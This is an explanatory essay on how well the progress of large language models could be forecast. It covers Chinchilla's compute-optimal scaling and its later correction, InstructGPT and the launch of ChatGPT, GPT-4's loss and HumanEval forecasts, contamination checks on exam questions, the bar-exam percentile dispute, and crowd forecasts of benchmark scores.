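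Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a model as large as GPT-3, so it is unclear how much of this applies to models of that size. If it does, a jump on a graph can be a real difference between two models that another pair of the same sizes would not have shown. Near such a threshold, even a forecaster with a perfect theory of scaling could give only the probability that the next model would have the skill.

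## Gains from data and instruction training, and the reaction to ChatGPT

The scaling laws of 2020 let developers estimate the loss of a larger model, provided that nothing else about the training changed. In 2022, researchers changed the training in two ways. DeepMind showed that the largest models had been trained on too little text for their size, and OpenAI showed that a little extra training on instructions could do more to please users than a hundredfold increase in parameters. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT the same year.

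### Smaller models and more text

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. Their developers trained all three on about 300 billion tokens, spending the extra compute mostly on model size, as Kaplan and colleagues had advised. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) tested that advice by training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters.

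They looked for the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways. They began by training models of many sizes for four different lengths each, then looked up which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute. Next they fixed the compute. For each of nine budgets they trained small models on a lot of text and large models on less, which gives a valley when loss is plotted against size, and they read off the size at the bottom. Lastly, they fitted one formula to the final losses:

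L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. Since compute is roughly 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget can lower one of these two terms only by raising the other.

By these methods, the best model size grows as C^0.50, C^0.49 or C^0.46, where C is compute, compared with C^0.73 in the 2020 advice. Someone with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about three times larger on about three times as much text. Under the 2020 advice, they would have trained a model more than five times larger on less than twice as much text.

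Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the discrepancy partly on the learning rate, which developers normally lower during a run. A model stopped in the middle of a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned to end there. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every model, so they overestimated the loss for shorter runs. They had also used smaller models, many with under 100 million parameters, and the best model size does not follow a perfectly straight line on logarithmic axes. Their way of counting embedding parameters, which Barkeshli and colleagues later singled out, may also have contributed.

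For Gopher's compute budget, the new estimates gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind trained a model at the upper end, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It was a quarter of Gopher's size and did better on almost everything:

| Test | Gopher (280B) | Chinchilla (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 subjects (%) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench, 62 tasks (%) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| LAMBADA, no examples (%) | 74.5 | 77.4 |
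| Natural Questions, 64 examples (%) | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| PIQA, physical common sense (%) | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Chinchilla's MMLU score was already above the 63.4% that a group of human forecasters had expected, on average, for the best model of June 2023. The comparison with Gopher is imperfect, because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of dividing text into tokens. Its training text was more than four times as large, so it was also more likely to include some of the test material. DeepMind had only these two comparable runs at that scale.

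### The corrected formula and GPT-3

The formula had a mistake in it. With the published constants, it recommends about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but DeepMind had used 20, in line with its other two methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit at Epoch AI. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they took it from a graph in the paper, working out each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. From 240 runs recovered in this way they obtained

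L = 1.8172 + 482 / N^0.3478 + 2085 / D^0.3658.

DeepMind's floor had been 1.69 and its data exponent 0.28. One of its researchers confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors of the runs instead of adding them, which, with the program's settings, made it stop before it had found the best fit. The paper had also rounded the data exponent down from 0.2849, which alone inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run. The original paper's narrow range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, had been a warning sign. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required some 600,000 training runs.

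The corrected formula still recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Its higher floor matters more for forecasting because it leaves less room for improvement. A model with GPT-3's size and data is 0.28 above the floor under the old constants and 0.19 above it under the new ones.

The table applies the corrected formula to GPT-3 and to DeepMind's two models. The second row divides GPT-3's compute in the best way.

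| | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| Same compute, best split | 53 billion | 990 billion | 0.090 | 0.085 | 1.992 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

These losses are on DeepMind's text, so they are not comparable with the 1.73 from OpenAI's curve. The constants are also uncertain (the 2085 has a standard error of 1,293), and small differences between rows are approximate.

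GPT-3's limited training data added more than twice as much to its loss as its limited number of parameters did. Ten times as many parameters would have lowered the loss by 0.03, and ten times as much text by 0.08. An infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens could not have reached a loss below 1.95. The first two of DeepMind's methods call for roughly 4 trillion tokens for a model of GPT-3's size, more than ten times what OpenAI used.

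But the mistake raised GPT-3's loss only slightly, by less than 0.02. The best split would have reached the same loss with about 60% of the compute. The formula gives a loss difference of 0.026 between Gopher and Chinchilla, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. If that estimate is roughly right, a forecaster would have needed very precise loss figures to predict the gain, and a way to convert them into scores.

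Using 20 tokens per parameter is also best only when training cost is the developer's sole concern, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out. A small model is cheaper to run, so a company with many users may prefer to train one on far more data. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

### Training on instructions

Next-token training produces a model that continues text, which is often not what a user wants. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote a list of further story assignments. Assignments on the web often come in lists, so this was a reasonable continuation. A version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions wrote the story.

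Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI made these tuned models, called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors had made up most of the prompts themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers at a time. From these rankings OpenAI trained a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is modelled as

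1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred and a lead of two points 88%. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores. A penalty kept it close to the fine-tuned version, because a model that drifts too far can find answers that the reward model overrates.

The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's input included examples to help it follow instructions. When InstructGPT and GPT-3 were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had the examples. Tuning the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

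These percentages depend on the prompts and the judges. Many of the test prompts came from people already using early InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. However, the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The contractors' preferences shaped the training, but a second group who took no part in it had similar preferences.

The small model had not become more knowledgeable than the large one. Human-feedback training lowered scores on several benchmarks, including DROP, a reading test that involves counting and sums. Mixing ordinary next-token training into the last stage recovered much of the loss, but not all of it on DROP. GPT-3 could also do many of the things that InstructGPT did if prompted with the right wording. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 answered the question about half the time, though in the example OpenAI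 printed it responded with multiple-choice options.

A forecaster could have predicted the loss and benchmark scores of GPT-3's successor perfectly and still have missed the improvement that customers noticed. During the first fine-tuning stage, the loss on held-out answers stopped improving after one pass through the data and then got worse, but people's ratings continued to improve with further passes. Most benchmarks test question answering and classification, which made up about 18% of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

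### Written-out working and code

Chain-of-thought prompting raises scores without further training. A model does about the same amount of computation for every token, so it can do very little if it has to answer a word problem at once. If it writes a hundred tokens of working first, it does about a hundred times as much computation and can use its intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's PaLM, prompted with eight worked examples, achieved the best score of the time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The previous best system was a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task, with a second model to check its answers. Nobody forecasting from GPT-3's results in 2020 could have accounted for chain-of-thought prompting, because it was not yet in use.

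Training on computer code changed the models, most clearly in programming. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI described GPT-3.5 as a series trained on a mix of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. In the results OpenAI published with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, while PaLM solved 26.2%. PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, almost the same as Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-3.5, so the difference probably came from something other than compute, and the code is the obvious candidate. Code may also have improved reasoning in general, since a program has to break a problem into explicit steps, but outsiders cannot test this without a version of GPT-3.5 trained only on text.

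### From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5

On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, both with five examples per question. OpenAI has never explained the 26-point gain. It did not publish GPT-3.5's size, the amount of text it was trained on or the proportion of that text that was code, and it did not name the GPT-3.5 model that produced the published scores. Results from other models narrow down the causes somewhat.

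Scale alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 43.9% to 70.0%. Chinchilla scored 67.6% with about 1.9 times GPT-3's compute and no instruction training, so a developer could achieve most of that gain with better use of data and a modest increase in compute. Gopher is stronger evidence, because DeepMind trained it on as many tokens as GPT-3 and it had only 1.6 times as many parameters, yet it scored 16 points higher. The formula predicts that the two models' losses would differ by less than 0.01 if they had trained on the same text. The quality of DeepMind's text, which was different from GPT-3's, may account for much of the gap in scores, although MMLU scores could also have risen steeply between the two sizes.

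Human feedback probably contributed little to the MMLU score. OpenAI later tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exam questions before and after human-feedback training, and the two versions did equally well on average. On DROP, the score rose from 36.5 for GPT-3 to 64.1 for GPT-3.5. This improvement very likely came from the earlier training on next-token prediction, since human-feedback training had lowered InstructGPT's DROP score.

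OpenAI may also have moved towards training on more text by then. Outsiders guess that GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters and took 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If both guesses are right, it was trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens, eight times as many as GPT-3.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) called it a sibling of InstructGPT. OpenAI had used the same methods with slightly different data, for which contractors had written whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The underlying GPT-3.5 model had finished training early that year. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense and might fail to answer a question in one wording but answer it in another.

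Developers had been able to use close relatives of ChatGPT for months before its release. OpenAI sold access to instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 models under names such as text-davinci-002, at first without disclosing that they were no longer GPT-3. In June 2022, Scott Alexander gave Marcus's questions to the "latest version of GPT-3", which was probably one of these models. OpenAI also used the name InstructGPT for tuned GPT-3.5 models. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI, recalled in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that ChatGPT started from the same language model as InstructGPT. The team therefore did not want to oversell it as "a big fundamental advance".

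OpenAI's staff expected little from ChatGPT. They called it a "low-key research preview", and Fedus told The Verge (*Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, 2024) that the program "couldn't even do arithmetic". Some employees thought a chatbot based on an old model might seem boring, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Others bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), but OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

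The Khaleej Times article cites two people with knowledge of the numbers who said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites outside estimates of 100 million in January. The lower figure has the better source, but even that is remarkable, since Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million. The employees who placed bets were wrong by a factor of at least ten, even though they knew the model better than almost anyone.

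### An old model and a new audience

Many AI researchers were unimpressed by ChatGPT. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in January 2023 that the techniques behind it were not particularly innovative and that other companies had similar technology. He was right about the techniques, since transformers dated from 2017, GPT-3 from 2020, and OpenAI had published its method of training on human feedback eight months before ChatGPT's launch.

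The public compared ChatGPT with the language technology most people knew, such as voice assistants like Alexa and free translation websites. Models like PaLM had stayed inside the companies that built them. Earlier in 2022, Gwern had remarked in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the gap between the best AI anywhere and the AI that ordinary people used was the largest in a long time. People who went from Alexa to ChatGPT therefore saw several years of progress at once.

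Some specialists were surprised for a similar reason. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) tried to trace the sources of GPT-3.5's abilities, and wrote within two weeks of ChatGPT's launch that it far exceeded what many language researchers had expected. Those researchers had based their expectations on the original GPT-3 and had not followed the tuned versions in between.

Access and a convenient interface seem to have changed the reaction to ChatGPT more than any new capability did. The language model was months old. OpenAI added a free website, a chat window and some training on conversations all at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A chat window alone was not enough, since Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta had withdrawn another language model, Galactica, after three days. The model also had to be good enough, and nobody knew beforehand how good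 it needed to be.

Gwern, who had thought about the future of large models more than most people, also failed to foresee the reaction to ChatGPT. In mid-2022 he predicted that the biggest technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models. They would use them behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, and startups would build the striking applications. He later called this his "most important wrong prediction". A smaller company did launch ChatGPT, but its success frightened the biggest companies into releasing their own chatbots. Gwern does not blame himself much, because he thinks nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular "a somewhat improved InstructGPT" with a better interface would be. He argues that ordinary people cannot say in advance what would convince them, and that it might have taken GPT-4.

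## GPT-4 (2023): what OpenAI predicted and what it did not

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* has very little on how the model was built, but a short section called "Predictable Scaling" describes two forecasts that OpenAI's staff made before training ended, one of the model's loss and one of its ability to write programs. OpenAI published no forecasts for GPT-4's other results, including its widely reported bar exam score.

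Developers usually find good training settings by trying several, but that is too expensive for a run of GPT-4's size. OpenAI therefore tried to develop software and training methods that would behave the same way at every size, so that it could work out the settings on small models. The forecasts were a check on this, because a final loss well above the forecast would have been a sign that some part of the method did not scale.

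### The loss forecast

For the loss, OpenAI used a scaling law with a floor:

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the floor. On OpenAI's graph, compute is a fraction of GPT-4's. In those units C is 1 for GPT-4, and the forecast is simply a + c.

OpenAI fitted the three constants to models trained in the same way as GPT-4, with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that limit is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is within the range of estimates for GPT-2's training compute. The extrapolation covered four orders of magnitude of compute, compared with two for GPT-3, so the floor mattered more.

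The staff made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. They measured the loss on OpenAI's internal code, a large body of text not in the training data. OpenAI reports that the formula predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" and shows this on a graph, but does not state the size of the error. The forecast covered only code, but the result probably applies more widely, because Kaplan and colleagues had found that the loss on different kinds of text falls roughly in parallel.

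### The HumanEval forecast

OpenAI also wanted to predict something closer to a skill. It chose HumanEval, the set of Python exercises, which a program can mark automatically. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that, averaged over a set of problems, it approximately follows a power law:

−mean(log pass rate) = α × C^(−k),

where α and k are positive constants. The left side is zero for a model that always succeeds, and it grows as successes become rarer.

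Suppose that a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute has a value of 2.3 on the left side, or a typical pass rate of e^(−2.3), which is 10%. If k is 0.25, a thousand times more compute multiplies the 2.3 by 1,000^(−0.25), or 0.178, which gives 0.41, a pass rate of 66%. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

| Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | −mean(log pass rate) | Typical pass rate |
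|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 7.27 | 0.07% |
| 1/10,000 | 4.09 | 1.7% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 1/100 | 1.29 | 27% |
| 1/10 | 0.73 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 66% |

The middle column falls by the same factor at every step, but the pass rate stays near zero for the first two models and then climbs quickly. Someone who looked only at the pass rates of those two models would see almost no progress. To use the formula, a forecaster has to measure very low pass rates accurately, which takes many attempts. The smallest model in the table, for example, succeeds about once in 1,400 tries.

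The forecast is also sensitive to k. The predicted pass rate for the largest model would be 56% if k were 0.20 and 75% if k were 0.30.

The "typical" pass rate is a geometric mean, which can be far below the ordinary average. If a model solves one problem on 1% of attempts and another on every attempt, the geometric mean is 10% but the average is 50.5%. So OpenAI's formula does not directly predict the score people usually quote for HumanEval, which was 67.0% for GPT-4.

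The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the method breaks down if any model never solves a given problem. OpenAI therefore restricted the formula to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions based only on information available before training began. The smaller models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. That limit is about what the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used, if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

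OpenAI published a graph for only one of the six groups, the third easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. It says the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems, but it does not say how much worse. The error may not have mattered much in practice, because the logarithm in the formula magnifies small differences when the pass rate is close to 100%. For example, if OpenAI had forecast 99% and GPT-4 had achieved 97%, the left side of the formula would be about three times the predicted value.

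The missing 15 problems matter more to the dispute over new abilities. A large model that solves a problem smaller models never solve may appear to have gained a new ability, and OpenAI's method cannot forecast this. OpenAI suggested that the power law holds for every problem in HumanEval, but could not test this for problems with pass rates too low to measure. It also noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

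### Falling trends that GPT-4 reversed

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, the task about bets from the Inverse Scaling Prize. Accuracy on the task had fallen as earlier models got larger, but it rose sharply in GPT-4. Wei, Kim and colleagues had reported similar reversals in Google's PaLM in 2022, so a well-informed forecaster might have suspected that the trend would reverse, but would not have known at what model size.

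GPT-4 did not reverse every such trend. The organisers of the prize obtained its results on five tasks, and *Inverse Scaling* describes a striking difference between two of them:

- Modus Tollens asks whether a conclusion follows from "if P then Q" and "not Q". Smaller models had scored near 100% and larger ones near 0%. GPT-4 was almost perfect.
- Memo Trap asks for an unusual ending to a familiar phrase, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". Accuracy had fallen with size, and GPT-4 was still below chance. Before training on human feedback, it did worse than every GPT-3 model.

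Performance on both tasks had clearly declined, so a forecaster with only the earlier scores could not have known that just one of them would recover. The swing on Modus Tollens may also be less dramatic than it looks. The right answer to every question is "Yes", so a model that tends to answer "No" gets nearly everything wrong, and a moderate change in that tendency can move its score from 0% to 100%.

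### How far to trust the forecasts

OpenAI published the forecasts together with the results, so outsiders cannot check when the forecasts were made or whether OpenAI made others that failed. They also cannot repeat the calculation, because OpenAI withheld the fitted constants and GPT-4's compute. OpenAI claimed only to have predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, and it reported no forecasts of exam scores.

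There are still good reasons to believe the loss forecast. GPT-3's loss had already followed a formula that OpenAI published in advance, so it is plausible that OpenAI could also predict GPT-4's. OpenAI also disclosed its forecasting error on the easiest HumanEval problems, though it could have omitted it. And it had a strong incentive to forecast accurately, because it was using small runs to choose the settings for a very expensive one.

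If OpenAI's account is accurate, a developer that keeps its training method fixed can forecast loss over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, and average success on some programming problems over a thousandfold increase. The programming result is a partial exception to Ganguli and colleagues' argument that benchmark scores are highly unpredictable. But the public could not have made this forecast, because it required access to OpenAI's smaller models. It also covered only skills that those models already had to a measurable degree.

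OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various abilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become "a common goal in the field". It is unclear how far that has happened. OpenAI's 2025 *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes the model as a research preview whose capabilities the company was still exploring. The team evidently had internal forecasts, because *GPT 4.5*, a commentator's notes on remarks by people who trained the model, records that its performance early in training was far below prediction. The shortfall was a useful warning that something had gone wrong, and performance improved considerably after the team fixed some problems.

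According to gentic.news, OpenAI more recently used 1.3 million anonymised conversations to predict how its models would misbehave after release, and fixed its predictions for GPT-5.4 before it saw any data on real use. Such forecasts can be useful for safety, but they do not show whether anyone can predict what a larger model will be able to do.

Forecasting from training compute also works less well for later models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A forecast based on training compute alone would therefore have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

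### Exams without a forecast

OpenAI tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on exams and programming exercises designed for people, and said it had not trained GPT-4 specifically for the exams. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on 26 of the 34 results OpenAI listed, the same on seven and worse on one. The table shows some of these results. AP exams are American school exams for university-level courses, with grades from 1 to 5.

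| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for lawyers (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| LSAT, for law school admission (120 to 180) | 149 | 163 |
| GRE Verbal, for graduate school (130 to 170) | 154 | 169 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| Biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 | 87 |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 | 4 |
| AP Psychology | 5 | 5 |
| AP English Language | 2 | 2 |
| AP English Literature | 2 | 2 |
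| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
| Leetcode programming, easy problems (out of 41) | 12 | 31 |
| Leetcode programming, hard problems (out of 45) | 0 | 3 |

GPT-3.5 already had the top grade on three of the seven exams where the score did not change: AP Psychology, Art History and Environmental Science. Both models got a 4 in AP World History. There was plenty of room for improvement on the other three, which were the two AP English exams and GRE Writing. But AP grades are coarse. A 2 in English Language covers about the 14th to the 44th percentile, so GPT-4 could have done better than GPT-3.5 without getting a higher grade.

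GPT-4's lower score on the AMC 10 is weak evidence of a decline. The test has 25 questions worth six points each, so GPT-4 got one fewer right than GPT-3.5. On the AMC 12, a harder contest, GPT-4 scored 60 and GPT-3.5 scored 30.

These results do not show whether GPT-4's gains were sudden, because OpenAI gave exam scores for only two generations of models. A forecaster who expected a general improvement would have been right about most exams but not the writing ones, and would have had little basis for predicting which scores would rise most.

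OpenAI found that human-feedback training barely changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions, which was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed much more. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. The microeconomics test has only 30 questions, so the drop amounts to four questions. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from next-token training. If so, the scores of smaller models trained the same way might have formed a useful curve for forecasting GPT-4's exam scores, but OpenAI has not published one.

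The comparison left out essays because a model without post-training is hard to test fairly on tasks that require following instructions. Human feedback mattered more on TruthfulQA, a test that offers popular misconceptions as wrong answers. GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test before training on human feedback, and much better afterwards.

### Exam questions in the training data

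Some of the questions might have been in GPT-4's training data. To check, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, took three random 50-character pieces of each question and searched for them in the training text. It then recalculated the score without the matching questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

None of the bar exam or Leetcode questions matched the training data. On the LSAT, 39% did, but GPT-4's score rose from 163 to 169 when those questions were excluded. The match rates were highest on the writing exams: 79% for AP English Language, 92% for AP English Literature and 100% for GRE Writing. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on these exams, so having seen the material gave it no obvious advantage.

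OpenAI's check for test questions in the training data would have missed a question that appeared on the web in different words. It could also flag harmless matches, because it compared only the text of the question, not the answer. A quarter of the HumanEval problems matched, but without them GPT-4's score would have fallen only from 67.0% to 65.6%. OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-bench had got into the training data by accident, and left that benchmark out of its results.

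OpenAI deliberately included part of the training set for GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on the benchmark, up from GPT-3.5's 57.1%. OpenAI advised against treating this result as a pure test of learning from examples in the input. For the same reason, the gain is not a clean measure of the effect of extra compute.

### The "top 10%" claim

OpenAI said that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on the bar exam and that GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%. The organisation that sets the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where its figure came from. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that it probably came from a footnote by the researchers who ran the test, from the legal software company Casetext and Stanford University. They wrote that a percentile chart for a recent exam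 would put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile.

On a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the February exam have failed before, and they score much lower on average than first-time candidates. On the Illinois chart for July, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

Martínez also compared GPT-4 with people taking the exam for the first time. He estimated their average score at 287.6 and assumed a bell curve. His percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 34 points, so GPT-4's score of 298 was only 0.3 standard deviations above the average. The table gives his estimated percentiles for different comparison groups.

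| Compared with | GPT-3.5, whole exam | GPT-4, whole exam | GPT-4, multiple choice | GPT-4, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 0th | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The abstract of his paper puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among those who passed, but his results imply the 45th. About 62% of first-time candidates scored below GPT-4, and 31% scored below the usual pass mark of 270. Among those who passed, the share who scored below GPT-4 is therefore (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%.

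Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice half of the exam 50 times, and it got 75.6% of the questions right on average, almost exactly the original result. It got 70.9% right when the prompt simply told it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included solved examples and detailed instructions. Those results convert to about 150 and 164 points out of 200, or the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates. A forecast of a bar exam score would therefore have to specify the prompt as well as the model.

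The essay score is less reliable. Official graders are trained and use a detailed marking scheme, but the researchers who tested GPT-4 graded its essays by comparing them with good answers published by the state of Maryland, without knowing what marks those answers had received. Other lawyers who graded samples blind gave the same marks or higher. Still, Martínez had reason to doubt such a large gain on the essays, because GPT-4 had not improved on the other writing exams. The difference may be that bar exam essays depend more on knowledge of the law than on the quality of the writing.

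The researchers who ran the test rejected Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. He did not dispute that GPT-4 had passed, since its score was 28 points above the usual pass mark, so the essay grades would have to be badly wrong to change the result. He also called the improvement over GPT-3.5 impressive. The 85-point gain is about 2.5 standard deviations among first-time candidates.

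Percentiles also make such a gain look more sudden than it is, because scores cluster around the average. Martínez estimates that going from 280 to 290 points moves a candidate past 12% of first-time test takers, while going from 340 to 350 moves them past only 3%. If a model's score rose by the same number of points in every generation, its percentile would barely change at first, then rise quickly as it passed the average candidate.

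## Outside forecasts of GPT-4 and its reception

Outsiders did not have the smaller models OpenAI used to make its forecasts, and did not know GPT-4's size or training compute. But several published forecasts before the release, so anyone can check the dates of those forecasts and how far off they were.

### The Hypermind forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part on Hypermind, a website that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. The benchmarks were MMLU, MATH (a set of problems from mathematics competitions), a test of image recognition and a test of video recognition.

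| Benchmark and deadline | Best score in 2021 | Crowd forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2022 | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 44% | 63.4% | 86.4% (GPT-4) |
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 6.9% | 21% | 69.6% (a fine-tuned GPT-4) |

Forecasters also assigned probabilities to a range of scores. In 2022 the results for MMLU and MATH both fell outside the crowd's 90% interval, the range that should contain the result nine times out of ten. If the four benchmarks were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would miss on two or more of them only about 5% of the time. The forecasters underestimated some results but overestimated the best score on the image benchmark, which tests whether a system can resist deliberately misleading pictures. They expected 70.4%, and the best score was 66.6%.

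The size of the error on MATH was partly luck. Google published Minerva's 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If Google had published it a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Minerva was a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text. Google used chain-of-thought prompting and took the most common of many answers to each problem. Neither technique was in general use when the forecasters made their predictions.

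Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were simply bad at forecasting. The prize money was about $20 per person for each question, and the website limited how wide a range people could enter. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, without limiting its ranges. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that MATH scores would be above 50.3% by 2026. Steinhardt concluded that the progress really was surprising. He had found the crowd's forecast of 52% for 2025 hard to believe himself, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have guessed even lower.

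In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which were much better. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast and the MATH result at the 41st. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting site, did slightly better. On Hypermind, another forecasting site, the updated median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods would already give about 74%. GPT-4's score was again far outside Hypermind's range. One forecaster had not answered the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result for months.

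Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by accident. He had expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from scaling up, and it did. He later guessed that GPT-4's size and training data had added about 11 points on MATH, and extra training on written-out solutions about 8. He had listed most of these causes beforehand, but had forgotten that a larger model would also be trained on more data.

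Two good forecasts are too few to establish a track record. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found that the crowd only narrowly beat chance. Most of the questions came due before GPT-4's release or soon after it. Some later forecasts have been closer. For 2025, according to Epoch AI, the median forecast on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks, however, forecasters were 20 points too low. In mid-January 2026, the writer of the newsletter Planned Obsolescence predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete that year with a 50% success rate, and by early March thought the prediction was clearly too conservative.

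### From a guess at compute to a score

Stephen McAleese published *GPT-4 Predictions* in February 2023, a month before the release. He tried to work out GPT-4's MMLU score from public information, in four steps:

- **Compute.** He assumed that OpenAI had used between 2,000 and 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for one to six months. His median was 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's compute, and the middle half of his range ran from 3.2 to 9.7 × 10²⁴.
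- **Size and data.** Altman had said that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, so McAleese assumed 175 billion parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla results then suggested about 4 trillion tokens.
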